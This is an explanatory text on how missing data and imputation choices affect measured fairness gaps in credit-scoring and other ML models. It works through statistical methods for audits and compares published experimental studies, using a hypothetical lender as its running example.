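The complete originals show how the model would treat applicants if the lender knew everyone's income. The reduced test set covers only people with complete records, and it matches the originals here only because group B's incomes are missing at random. Only the imputed test set describes the decisions applicants actually get. A repayer in group B has a 42% chance of a loan, but an auditor who deleted the incomplete records would report 70%.

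A deployed system cannot drop people whose data are incomplete. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that a model that cannot accept missing values needs either an imputer or fewer columns when it is in use. If a lender automatically rejects incomplete applications, those rejections are decisions too, and counting them as refusals gives a TPR of 0.42 again. The complete test set is appropriate only if the lender will obtain every missing value before it decides.

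Medical researchers have studied this problem in more detail, but for accuracy rather than fairness. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios with different missing-data mechanisms and ways of handling missing values. If a hospital planned to use mean imputation on new patients, every other way of handling the test data gave biased estimates of the model's performance. Fairness gaps are calculated from the same predictions, so they should have the same problem. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, guidance from 2024, advises testing the method that the model's developers recommend for handling missing data in practice, but notes that most existing models come with no recommendation.

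### A reversal on German credit

The choice of test set can change which method of handling missing data looks fairest. In an earlier version of their paper, from March 2025, Bhatti and colleagues tested models on complete data and on data filled in with the imputer from the training data. On German credit, with age as the protected attribute, mode imputation had the smallest demographic parity gap on the imputed test data but was less fair than the alternatives on the complete test data.

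One possible cause is that mode imputation makes people look more alike. Suppose a model approves everyone with a healthy bank account, which 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones have. On complete data the gap is 0.20. If the account status is missing for a random half of each group, and mode imputation fills in "healthy" because it is the most common value, the approval rates become 90% and 80%, and the gap halves. If the status is missing for a random 30% of older applicants and 70% of younger ones, the rates become 86% and 88%. The measured gap is then only 0.02, although the same model still has a gap of 0.20 on complete data.

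The training data may also have contributed. Mode imputation puts many people in the most common category who don't belong there, so a model trained on the imputed data may give that category the wrong weight. This could widen the gap when everyone's true category is known. Chance could be a third cause, because German credit has only 1,000 records and a test set containing a third of them includes few young people. Repeating the split averages out some of the noise but reuses the same 1,000 people.

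The first explanation seems most likely, since Bhatti and colleagues used a missing rate of 50%, and at that rate the filled-in value affects many predictions. Their 2026 version takes its results from the complete test sets, so they show how each method affects the trained model. A lender that plans to use mode imputation on new applicants could therefore see different gaps.

### Leakage from the test data

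Leakage occurs when information that will not be available in practice affects a model's test results. Fitting the imputer on the test data is a common cause. Suppose recorded incomes average $42,000 in the training data and $45,000 in the test data, and the lender approves everyone above $44,000. The deployed system would fill in $42,000 and refuse every applicant with a missing income. An auditor who recalculated the mean from the test data would fill in $45,000 and approve them all. Imputing the whole table before splitting it also causes leakage, because the test incomes then affect the values filled in for the training data.

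Leakage is worse if the imputer uses the test outcomes, a concern that *The estimation and use of predictions for the assessment of model performance* (2015) raises about multiply imputed data. As a safeguard, *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome* (2020) proposes finalising the whole prediction method before applying it to people whose outcomes it has not used.

The one exception is when the lender will always know every income before it decides. The auditor then wants to estimate the results on the complete test set. In Tsvetanova and colleagues' simulations, multiple imputation that included the outcome gave unbiased estimates for this purpose, as long as missingness did not depend on the missing value itself. The auditor can use the outcome to reconstruct the test data because the lender will never need it to fill in an applicant's income.

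### When users impute differently

Theorem 2 in *Fairness without Imputation*, which came up earlier, limits how far a fairness gap can widen when users fill in missing values differently from the developer. Users may have no choice, because releasing the mean of the training data can reveal private information. The limit is:

gap with the user's imputer ≤ gap with the developer's imputer + K × (p_A × d_A + p_B × d_B)

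The gap here is the absolute difference between the two groups' average losses. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and a correct one as 0, the gap is the difference in error rates. K is the largest possible loss, and p is the share of a group whose value is missing. For the people in a group who have missing values, d is the distance between the two versions of their filled-in data, including the outcomes. As in Zhang and Long's limit, this distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

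Suppose the missing rates are 0.3 and 0.1, both distances are 0.2 and the largest loss is 1. The gap can then grow by at most 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08. A model with a gap of 0.03 in the developer's tests could have a gap of up to 0.11 in use.

The proof starts from the fact that people with complete records get the same predictions whichever imputer is used. Among people with missing values, the average loss can change by at most K × d, so the average for the whole group can change by at most K × p × d. In the worst case, one group's loss rises and the other's falls, so the gap between them changes by the two amounts combined. The theorem assumes that only one column has missing values and that they are missing completely at random (MCAR) within each group.

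The limit is often too loose to be useful. If the two imputers give different values to only 20% of the people with missing incomes, d is at most 0.2. But if the developer fills in every missing income with $42,000 and the user fills in $42,100, d is 1 because the two versions have no filled-in incomes in common. With the same missing rates, the limit is then 0.40, although a difference of $100 may not change any decisions. A user who has the model can instead run it with several plausible fill values and compare the gaps.

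### Missingness shift

Even with the right imputer, test results can mislead if different values will be missing once the model is in use. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) defines missingness shift more narrowly, as a change in the missing-data mechanism, P(R | X, Y), while the joint distribution of the true features and outcomes, P(X, Y), stays the same. R again records which values are missing.

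In their example, a regional healthcare provider in the US had recorded only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although between 75.7% and 90.3% of adults in the region had received at least one dose. Many of the patients had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise sharply as soon as the form was in use, without any change in the patients.

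Missingness shift can change a fairness gap even if the model and the imputer stay the same. Suppose 10% of group B's incomes are missing at random in the test data and the lender replaces each missing income with a figure just below the cut-off. B's TPR is then 0.63 and the equal opportunity gap is 0.17. If a new online form raises the missing share to 40%, the TPR falls to 0.42 and the gap grows to 0.38.

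Zhou and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor does not change if missing values are marked and missingness depends at most on columns that are always complete. That result concerns accuracy, but the lender's gap can still grow because more people in group B have missing incomes. Without marks, the model can fail. Suppose two columns contain the same information, and in training the first is nearly always recorded while the second nearly always shows a false zero. A linear model will rely on the first, and if the pattern reverses in use, it will do no better than predicting the average outcome for everyone.

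Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) warn in *Prediction with Missing Data* that developers who try to avoid missing data can create a missingness shift, for instance by taking measurements for a study that doctors will not take in practice. An auditor who knows what missing rates to expect can delete further values from the test data to match those rates, then fill in the deleted values with the deployed imputer.

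### Sampling error

A measured gap would also vary by chance if the lender tested its model on another sample of applicants. For a rate p among n people, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a gap between two separate groups, the squared standard errors add up. The lender's TPR is 0.8 among 500 repayers in group A and 0.7 among 300 in group B:

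standard error of the TPR gap = √(0.8 × 0.2/500 + 0.7 × 0.3/300) = 0.032

If the auditor loses a random half of the records, both sample sizes halve and the standard error rises by a factor of √2, to 0.045. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap:

| Metric | Gap | Interval with all records | Interval with half the records |
|---|---|---|---|
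| Equal opportunity | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| Predictive equality | 0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Demographic parity | 0.22 | 0.18 to 0.26 | 0.16 to 0.28 |

Missing records increase the standard error of the TPR gap more when they come from the smaller group. Losing half of B's repayers and none of A's raises it to 0.041, whereas losing half of A's and none of B's raises it to 0.037.

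An audit that uses all the records would have about an 88% chance of finding a true TPR gap of 0.10 statistically significant (the interval excludes zero). With half the records, the chance is about 60%. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to choose the size of each group before the audit starts. An auditor who expects to delete incomplete records should plan for the number that will remain.

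Many audits compare a gap with a fixed threshold and ignore sampling error. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, repeated such audits on 20 random splits of the COMPAS and Adult data. For one small group in COMPAS, the demographic parity gap exceeded a threshold of 0.1 in about half of the splits, although the intervals for the gap consistently included zero. For one large group in Adult, the gap was below the threshold but clearly different from zero. Some groups are too small for any conclusion. When a model gives 90% of people a negative prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions, before their test can detect a disadvantage.

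### The bootstrap and small groups

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without a formula, which helps with metrics that take a maximum, such as the equalised odds gap:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size by picking records at random from the original, allowing repeats and keeping the number in each group fixed.
2. Calculate the gap in the new test set.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

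*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods for early-warning systems, used 5,000 repetitions for each group and metric. It kept each method's learned settings fixed, so the intervals reflect uncertainty from testing but not from retraining. For a deployed system, the auditor should keep the imputer fixed too, since it is part of the model under test.

The bootstrap cannot make up for a shortage of records. Suppose only ten repayers in a group have complete records and the model approves all ten. Every bootstrap sample will also have a TPR of 1, so the interval will have zero width. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that bootstrap intervals match those from the usual formula in moderate to large groups, but both generally fail in small ones.

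For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They start by treating every possible set of probabilities as equally likely, update this with the observed counts, and draw many sets of probabilities from the result. They then calculate the gap for each draw and take the middle 95% of these gaps as the interval. For the group with ten approvals out of ten, the same approach gives a TPR interval of about 0.72 to 1.

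When an audit tests many groups at the 5% level, about one in 20 fair comparisons will look unfair by chance. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) adapts the bootstrap to cover many groups at once.

### Pooling multiple imputations

When the auditor wants to know what the gap would be if every value were known, the filled-in values add another source of uncertainty. Multiple imputation, of which MICE is one form, takes this into account. The auditor calculates the gap in each completed version of the test data and combines the results with Rubin's rules:

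pooled gap = average of the gaps

total variance = within-imputation variance + (1 + 1/m) × between-imputation variance

Here m is the number of completed versions. The within-imputation variance is the average squared standard error, and the between-imputation variance measures how much the gaps differ between versions.

Suppose five versions of the lender's test data have equal opportunity gaps of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.13, each with a standard error of about 0.032. The pooled gap is 0.10. The within-imputation variance is 0.00102 and the between-imputation variance is 0.00035, so the total variance is 0.00102 + 1.2 × 0.00035 = 0.00144, and the pooled standard error is 0.038.

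Bhatti and colleagues leave multiple imputation out of their study on the grounds that no methodology exists for properly pooling fairness metrics. That claim is too strong, because *Combining estimates of interest in prognostic modelling studies after multiple imputation* (2009) recommends Rubin's rules for any estimate that is approximately normally distributed or can be transformed to be. Ferrara and colleagues prove that differences in selection rates and TPRs are approximately normal in large samples, and their general theorem also covers other metrics based on the confusion matrix. Medical researchers already pool performance measures this way, as *Development and Validation of Esophageal Squamous Cell Carcinoma Risk Prediction Models* (2023) did across five imputed test sets. Good evidence on how well the rules work for fairness metrics still seems to be missing, especially when groups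 are small.

The pooled gap may also differ from the gap in the lender's actual decisions. Suppose 100 of B's 300 repayers have missing incomes, and each of them scores above the cut-off in three of the five versions. The model approves 140 of the other 200. Averaging over the five versions gives a TPR of (140 + 60)/300 = 0.67. But a lender can make only one decision about each applicant. If it averages each person's five scores and the averages are just above the cut-off, it approves all 100 and the TPR is 0.80. If the averages are just below, it approves none of them and the TPR is 0.47.

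An auditor of a system that averages scores should therefore average them before calculating a single gap. Such systems are uncommon because, as Catoire and colleagues note, developers generally cannot apply multiple imputation to one new person at a time. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues similarly note in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)* (2020) that many methods for filling in values on the spot in hospitals need immediate access to other patients' data.

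### Ratios and absolute values

Ratios need a transformation before pooling. Suppose one completed version has a selection ratio (B ÷ A) of 0.5 and another has a ratio of 2. Their average is 1.25, which suggests that the model favours group B. If the ratio is A ÷ B instead, the values are 2 and 0.5, and the same average suggests that the model favours group A. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives a ratio of 1 either way. *Prostate cancer*, a study of survival rates after multiple imputation, uses a different transformation to make Rubin's rules suitable. Logarithms also give better confidence intervals for ratios. For the lender's selection ratio of 0.56, the 95% interval is 0.50 to 0.63, well below four-fifths.

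It is better to pool the signed gaps and take the absolute value at the end than to pool absolute gaps. Absolute gaps cannot be negative, so they never cancel out. If two versions of the test data give gaps of 0.05 and −0.05, the average absolute gap is 0.05, although the signed gaps average to zero. The earlier warning against averaging signed gaps applies to separately trained models, whereas these gaps are different estimates for the same model and the same people. For equalised odds, the auditor can pool the TPR and FPR gaps separately and then take the larger absolute value.

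Sampling error also inflates absolute gaps. With a standard error of 0.032, the measured absolute gap would still average about 0.025 for a model with no true TPR gap. With half the records, the average would be about 0.036. Deleting records can therefore make a fair model look less fair, even if the deletion is completely random.

### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who does not trust any imputer can calculate how large or small the gap could be if every missing value were known. In the lender's file, 20 of A's 500 repayers and 60 of B's 300 have no income recorded. Suppose the model approves 384 of A's 480 repayers with complete records and 168 of B's 240. With their true incomes, the remaining repayers might all get loans or might all be refused:

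- A's TPR is between 384/500 = 0.768 and 404/500 = 0.808.
- B's TPR is between 168/300 = 0.56 and 228/300 = 0.76.
- The equal opportunity gap is between 0.768 − 0.76 = 0.008 and 0.808 − 0.56 = 0.248.

The range is 0.24 wide, which is the sum of the two missing shares, 4% and 20%. The whole range is positive, so within this sample the model favours A's repayers whatever the missing incomes are. If 25% of B's repayers had missing incomes, a range calculated the same way would include zero. The bounds don't include sampling error, so the auditor would have to widen the range at both ends to account for it.

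*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) extends this approach to organisations whose data is split across separate datasets. It finds the joint distributions consistent with all the datasets and calculates the fairness metrics across that set of distributions.

### Sensitivity analysis

Worst-case bounds include some very unlikely situations. A sensitivity analysis instead varies one assumption at a time and shows how the gap changes. It is most useful when values may be missing not at random (MNAR), because nobody can check a model of such missingness in practice, as Catoire and colleagues note.

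For the lender, suppose the model would approve A's repayers with missing incomes at the same rate as A's others, 80%. B's repayers with recorded incomes have an approval rate of 70%, and the auditor can vary the rate for those without:

| Approval rate if B's missing incomes were known | B's TPR | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 70% (same as recorded) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
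| 95% | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.76 | 0.04 |

If the auditor would accept a gap of 0.05, the conclusion changes only when the model would approve at least 95% of B's repayers with missing incomes. Statisticians call this threshold a tipping point. Someone who knows how applicants fill in the form may be able to judge whether such a high approval rate is plausible. With multiple imputation, the auditor can do the same analysis by raising or lowering all of B's imputed incomes by a fixed amount, such as $5,000, and recalculating the gap.

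### What an audit should report

Readers often cannot tell how a study handled missing data. *External validation of multivariable prediction models*, a 2014 review of 78 medical studies, found that 42 did not mention missing data at all and only 8 gave the number of missing values for each predictor. A fairness audit should report at least:

- the number and share of missing values in each column, by group, outcome and prediction
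- how the system handles missing values in use, and whether the test did the same
- which data the auditor used to fit the imputer, and whether it used the protected group or the outcome
- the number of records the auditor deleted from each group
- the confusion matrix for each group, with the cut-off and the meaning of a positive prediction
- signed gaps for every metric tested, since Ferrara and colleagues warn that auditors could hide bias by choosing a favourable one
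- separate results for people with complete and incomplete records, where there are enough of both
- confidence intervals, the method behind them and the smallest count they depend on
- the number of imputations and the pooling method, if the auditor used multiple imputation
- worst-case bounds or a sensitivity analysis, if the audit draws conclusions about what the gap would be with complete data
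- any expected change in how the organisation collects its data

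## What the comparative experiments found

Several teams have tested many ways of handling missing data on the same datasets and compared the fairness gaps, but their conclusions conflict. One study finds the smallest gaps after deletion, while another advises firmly against deletion. Mode imputation appears to be one of the fairest methods in the first version of a paper and one of the least fair in a later version. Differences in experimental setup explain much of the disagreement, but not all.

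### Nine imputers and three classifiers

Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, deleted values completely at random (MCAR) from the Adult, COMPAS and German credit datasets. They filled the gaps with nine imputers, including the mean, the median, the most frequent value, an average of the 21 most similar records and a repeated regression. They then trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a linear support vector machine. They ran each of 2,088 scenarios 100 times, producing 208,800 sets of results. The missing rates were low, between 1% and 10% according to Bhatti and colleagues.

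The fairness metrics were the demographic parity gap, the ratio of selection rates, the equal opportunity gap and, for equalised odds, the sum of the absolute gaps in true and false positive rates. Caton and colleagues also used the Theil index, which measures how unequally a model distributes benefits among individuals.

Both the imputer and the classifier had statistically significant effects on fairness and on performance. There was also a consistent interaction, meaning that the effect of an imputer depended on which classifier followed it. These invented equal opportunity gaps show why that matters:

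| | Mode imputation | Nearest-neighbour imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.11 |

On average the two imputers look equally fair, but the choice between them changes the gap by 0.04 with either classifier, in opposite directions.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of an effect here, because each of the nine imputers had roughly 23,000 runs. If gaps vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, a difference of 0.001 between two imputers is significant but too small for an applicant to notice. Repeated runs on three datasets also can't show whether the result would hold on others.

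Bhatti and colleagues object that the study combined the results from all three datasets before presenting them, which could hide effects that differ between datasets. MCAR deletion is also a limitation because both groups lose values equally often, so the experiment leaves out the unequal missingness that caused many of the distortions in the lender examples.

### Deletion against three simple imputers

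Bhatti and colleagues used the same three datasets but removed values more deliberately. They ranked the columns by how well each predicted the outcome and the protected attribute, then removed values from columns near the top of either or both rankings. In the MAR scenarios, where missingness depends only on observed data, disadvantaged groups lost more values. They made half of all records incomplete, the default proportion in their software.

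The experiments compared deletion with mode, regression and nearest-neighbour imputation, each followed by logistic regression, a random forest, boosting (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) or a support vector machine. Every classifier was tuned for accuracy and had no access to the protected attribute, although the regression and nearest-neighbour imputers could use it. The metrics were accuracy and the gaps in demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality.

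In the February 2026 version of the paper, which measures the gaps on complete test data, deletion gave the smallest gaps on average. Mode and nearest-neighbour imputation gave the largest. Among the classifiers, random forests had the smallest gaps.

The March 2025 version put more emphasis on data missing at random (MAR), where mode imputation often gave the smallest gaps. That result came from imputed test data, and for German credit it reversed when the test data were complete. The two versions therefore agree more closely than their summaries suggest.

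The earlier version also reports results by the type of column that lost values. For predictive equality between men and women in Adult, with boosting, the ranking changed each time:

| Column with missing values | Result |
|---|---|
| Closely related to the outcome | Smallest gap after deletion, but little difference between methods |
| Closely related to sex | Smallest gap after mode imputation |
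| Closely related to both | Largest gap after mode imputation, especially under MCAR |

When values were missing from columns closely related to the outcome, fairness gaps under MAR often differed from those under the other two mechanisms, but not in a consistent direction. Under MAR, predictive equality gaps were smaller on German credit, while equal opportunity gaps were larger on Adult.

The 2026 version's table of significance tests shows that the missing-data mechanism affected the demographic parity and predictive equality gaps between men and women in Adult, although the summary plays down the mechanism. The experiments removed values only from Adult's capital gain column. Most people in Adult have no capital gain, so mode imputation fills in zero. That is usually correct, but it erases the rare large gains that are strong evidence of a high income. The Adult results may therefore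 reflect this unusual column more than mode imputation in general.

Bhatti and colleagues suggest that nearest-neighbour imputation produces larger gaps because it restores the original values more faithfully, including any bias in them. They assumed this accuracy rather than basing it on measured imputation errors. The explanation also fits the 2026 results poorly, since mode imputation is much cruder and also produced large gaps.

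### Fifteen techniques on seven datasets

*Still More Shades of Null* is the largest of these comparisons, with 29,736 experimental pipelines. Each pipeline combined a dataset, a way of removing values, a technique for handling them, a type of model and a random seed. Arif Khan and colleagues compared 15 techniques, from deletion and median imputation to missForest and several neural imputers, across six types of model. Their datasets cover diabetes, heart disease, German credit, bank marketing, law school, and income and employment from newer US census data. They range in size from fewer than 1,000 records to 302,640.

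In the main tests, 30% of the records were incomplete in both the training and test data. The missing values were MCAR, MAR, MNAR (missingness depends on unobserved values) or a mixture of all three. The researchers also corrected faults in existing software. For example, the original missForest code refitted the imputer whenever it processed a test set, which leaked information from the test data.

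The experiments measured fairness mainly by the gap in true positive rate (TPR). The highlighted results come from the model with the highest F1 score on each dataset. Where a dataset had two protected attributes, the experiments compared people who were disadvantaged on both, such as non-white women, with everyone else.

The main result is that most imputers left the TPR gap close to that of a model trained on complete data, whether that original gap was large or small. This held under all three mechanisms and the mixture. The exception was BoostClean, which changed the gap in both directions:

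| Dataset | Unprivileged group | Gap with complete data | Gap with BoostClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Non-white women | 0.10 | About 0 |
| Law school | Non-white women | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Bank marketing | Under 25 or over 60 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Heart disease | Women | −0.01 | 0.02 |

BoostClean repeatedly chooses an imputer, fills in the training data and fits a new model, then combines the models into one. It therefore changes both the classifier and the filled-in values, and either change could have moved the gap. Arif Khan and colleagues classify it as multiple imputation, but it works differently from MICE, so its mixed results are not good evidence about MICE.

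The model for the bank data predicts who will open a term deposit. Among people under 25 or over 60, 34% opened one, compared with 11% of everyone else. The model correctly identified a larger share of the depositors in the first group than in the second, although Arif Khan and colleagues call the first group disadvantaged. When BoostClean halved the absolute gap, it reduced an advantage held by the group that the fairness test was meant to protect.

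Deletion reduced the same gap under MAR and MNAR. The researchers' explanation, that disadvantaged people had withheld unfavourable information, doesn't fit the bank data well. In the MAR scenario, education and job were missing more often for people aged 30 or over (18%) than for younger people (12%), and most people aged 30 or over belong to the supposedly privileged group.

More sophisticated imputers had no clear advantage in fairness. Two methods designed for MNAR data did not beat the others even when the data were MNAR. On the employment data, the slowest imputer took about 29 hours to train, while filling in medians and modes took about one second.

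### Fairer imputation and fairer models

Arif Khan and colleagues tested whether an imputer that is equally accurate for each group produces a fairer model. For each technique, they compared the difference between groups in the quality of the imputed values with the final model's TPR gap.

The experiments measured imputation quality in three ways, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the imputed values have the same distribution as the true ones and grows as the distributions move apart. On German credit with mixed missingness, the difference in KL divergence between groups ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5 across five techniques, but all five led to models with almost the same TPR gap, about 0.02. On the diabetes data under MAR, four techniques had a difference close to zero, but the absolute TPR gap ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

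The fairness of an imputer also depended heavily on the missingness mechanism. For missForest on German credit, the difference in KL divergence was −0.4 under MAR, 1.1 under MNAR and 2.25 under MCAR. The models' TPR gaps varied much less across mechanisms.

Overall imputation quality was an equally poor predictor of model quality. On the diabetes data, one technique replaced missing categories with a new category, which works much like a missingness indicator. This never recovers the true category, so the technique's imputation F1 score was near zero. Other techniques scored close to 1, but all the techniques, including this one, produced models with high F1 scores.

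A model can also make up for a badly imputed column by relying on other columns. An imputation error changes a decision only if it moves someone's score across the cut-off. Equalising imputation errors may still be worthwhile when a model depends heavily on one column, as in Tadayontahmasebi and colleagues' test with an artificial outcome.

The German credit and diabetes examples are weak evidence on their own because the groups are small. A German credit test set has 300 people, of whom about 17 are women aged 25 or under with good credit. One different prediction among them changes their TPR by six percentage points. But the researchers saw similar patterns across the other datasets and measures, which strengthens the evidence against a close link.

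### When missingness changes after training

The TPR gap was less stable when the training and test data had different patterns of missing values. Arif Khan and colleagues tested every pairing of the three missingness mechanisms. They also varied the share of incomplete training records from 10% to 50% while holding the test share at 30%, then held the training share at 30% and varied the test share.

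The gaps did not follow a consistent pattern. For missForest on the diabetes data, the absolute TPR gap compared with that of a model trained on complete data was:

| Training mechanism | 10% of training records incomplete | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | Larger | About the same | Larger |
| MAR | About the same | Larger | About the same |

With MCAR training data, missForest did best when the training and test rates matched, but with MAR training data it did worst. With MNAR training data, the gap grew as the training rate rose when the test values were MCAR or MAR, but stayed constant when they were MNAR.

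As the missing rate in the test data increased, the gap generally grew for BoostClean and two neural imputers, while missForest and two other learned imputers were robust. For deletion, the gap grew when both datasets were MCAR or both were MNAR, but shrank when both were MAR.

Arif Khan and colleagues conclude that fairness is highly sensitive to missingness shift. They may be right, but chance could account for much of the irregularity in the diabetes results. Of the 905 people, 633 are in the training set and 272 are left for testing. Going by the shares in the full dataset, the test set has about 33 women and 46 men with diabetes. If the true positive rate is around 85% for both sexes, the standard error of the gap is 0.08. The earlier range of 0.04 to 0.12 corresponds to different predictions for fewer than three of these women.

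The researchers used six random seeds and tested every technique on the same people, so comparisons between techniques are less noisy than this standard error suggests. But a pattern that reverses between MCAR and MAR training for no obvious reason needs a larger dataset to confirm. On the bank data, which have about 8,000 test records, models trained on MCAR data had a better TPR gap on MNAR test data than on MCAR test data. On the diabetes data, the gap was worse on MNAR test data. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the dataset.

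### Automated cleaning and higher missing rates

Guha and colleagues studied automated data cleaning, which repairs missing values, outliers and wrong labels without a person checking each one. They evaluated more than 26,000 models on five datasets, using errors that were already in the data. Cleaning usually had no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. When it did affect fairness, it was more likely to reduce it than improve it, and the direction often depended on the metric and on how the researchers defined the groups.

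This broadly agrees with the results for most imputers in *Still More Shades of Null*, which Arif Khan and colleagues cite as support. The studies share some researchers, so they are not fully independent, but they complement each other because one used real errors and the other used data whose true values were known.

In work from 2025 and 2026, Mangussi and colleagues compared six imputers on thirteen datasets, with missing rates from 10% to 60%. An imputer based on an autoencoder had near-perfect fairness scores, so an analyst who looked only at fairness would have chosen it, but it led to poor classification. MICE kept the F1 score within 10% of the baseline.

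### The five studies side by side

| Study | Datasets | Missing values | Methods | Main fairness result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caton and colleagues | Adult, COMPAS, German credit | 1–10%, MCAR | Nine imputers, three classifiers | The imputer's effect depends on the classifier |
| Bhatti and colleagues, 2026 version | Adult, COMPAS, German credit | 50% of records, three mechanisms | Deletion and three imputers, four classifiers | Smallest gaps after deletion, largest after mode and nearest-neighbour imputation |
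| Arif Khan and colleagues | Seven, from health, finance, education, marketing and employment | 30% of records in the main tests, three mechanisms, mixtures and shifts | 15 techniques, six model types | Most imputers preserve the original TPR gap unless missingness shifts |
| Guha and colleagues | Five | Real missing values and other errors | Automated cleaning | Usually no significant effect, but harm more often than benefit |
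| Mangussi and colleagues | Thirteen | 10–60% | Six imputers | Near-perfect fairness from an autoencoder, with poor classification |

The study results in the table appear to conflict on how much the handling method matters, whether deletion is a good choice, and whether the missing-data mechanism affects fairness.

### Test data and missing rates

The 2026 results from Bhatti and colleagues show how a trained model treats people with no missing values. Arif Khan and colleagues removed values from the test data as well and imputed them, so the gaps they measured also include the effects of imputation errors in the test data. The methods could therefore rank differently under these two designs, even with identical training data.

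The difference grows with the missing rate. Suppose the lender with 2,000 applicants fills in every missing income with a figure just below the cut-off, and incomes are missing at random within each group. The lender's TPRs with complete data are 0.80 in group A and 0.70 in group B:

| Share missing in A | Share missing in B | A's TPR | B's TPR | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
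| 10% | 10% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

On complete test data, the same model would have a gap of 0.10 in every row. At the low, equal missing rates in Caton and colleagues' experiment, even this crude imputer changes the gap by only 0.01. At a missing rate of 50%, the gap appears to halve because the model refuses more people in both groups. When B's missing rate is twice A's, the gap grows by more than half, although far fewer values are missing than in the row above.

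Missing rates therefore can't explain the results without information on how the missing values are divided between groups. But they help explain why Caton and colleagues could find statistically significant effects that might be too small to matter in practice.

Arif Khan and colleagues describe deletion only as dropping the rows with missing values. If that includes test rows, deletion's scores come from a different set of people than the imputers' scores. Bhatti and colleagues used complete test data to avoid this problem.

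### Columns and the strength of each mechanism

The studies also removed different information. Caton and colleagues chose columns at random, so some of the missing values may have been in columns that the model hardly used. The 2026 version of Bhatti and colleagues' paper removed only capital gain from Adult. For the census income task, Arif Khan and colleagues removed age, education, marital status and weekly working hours. These useful predictors overlap, so a model can partly replace one with the others, whereas a large capital gain is harder to replace.

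The choice of columns and missing rates could also explain the disagreement over mechanisms. Wang and Singh found that MAR and MNAR harmed fairness much more than MCAR, while Arif Khan and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. But many of the latter's scenarios differed only mildly from MCAR:

| Dataset and intended mechanism | Column | Missing rates |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, MAR | Working hours | 20% for women, 10% for men |
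| Heart disease, MNAR | Cholesterol | 16% if abnormal, 14% if normal |
| Law school, MAR | Family income | 15% for non-white students, 15% for white students |

In the law school scenario, the missing rate for family income was supposed to depend on race, but it was the same for both groups, so the data in that column were in effect MCAR. The effect of a two-point difference in the missing rate for cholesterol would also be hard to detect in a fairness gap.

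These mild scenarios may well be more realistic than a test in which one group loses four times as many values as another. They show that moderate differences in missingness need not change the TPR gap much. The significant effects in Adult suggest that the mechanism can still matter when the differences are large.

### Pooled results and the choice of classifier

Bhatti and colleagues' objection to pooling datasets also applies to some results in *Still More Shades of Null*. Arif Khan and colleagues correlated the use of each technique or model type with a small absolute TPR gap across their pipelines. Under MCAR, the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.03 for all 15 techniques and ranged from −0.11 to 0.19 for the six model types. With mixed missingness, the highest correlation for a model type was 0.55. The choice of model therefore mattered more on average, but an individual imputer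 could still have had a large effect on a single dataset.

The paper calls deletion the least effective strategy for accuracy, fairness and stability. In the same correlations, deletion under MNAR had the worst correlation with F1 of all 15 techniques (−0.07) but the best with a small TPR gap, although that was only 0.03. Bhatti and colleagues often found a similar pattern, in which deletion led to smaller gaps and lower accuracy, so the two papers disagree about deletion more in their advice than in their results.

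Deletion lowers accuracy more when the dataset is small. In Bhatti and colleagues' experiments, the German credit training set has about 670 records, and losing half of them leaves about 330, compared with about 15,000 for Adult. Accuracy fell after deletion on German credit, while on Adult it depended mainly on the classifier.

The main results in *Still More Shades of Null* also come from the best model for each dataset. A strong model can often compensate for poor imputation, so those gaps may be less stable with weaker models. In Bhatti and colleagues' 2025 comparison of all four classifiers, nearest-neighbour imputation followed by logistic regression often had the largest gap on the Adult dataset. An organisation that has to use a simple model may need to choose its imputer more carefully.

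### The metric and the groups

The same change to a model can improve one metric and worsen another. Suppose a new imputer raises the lender's TPR in group A from 0.80 to 0.90 and its false positive rate (FPR) in group B from 0.10 to 0.15, and leaves the other two rates unchanged:

| Metric | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Predictive equality | 0.10 | 0.05 |
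| Demographic parity | 0.22 | 0.235 |

A study of predictive equality would recommend the new imputer, and a study of either other metric would reject it.

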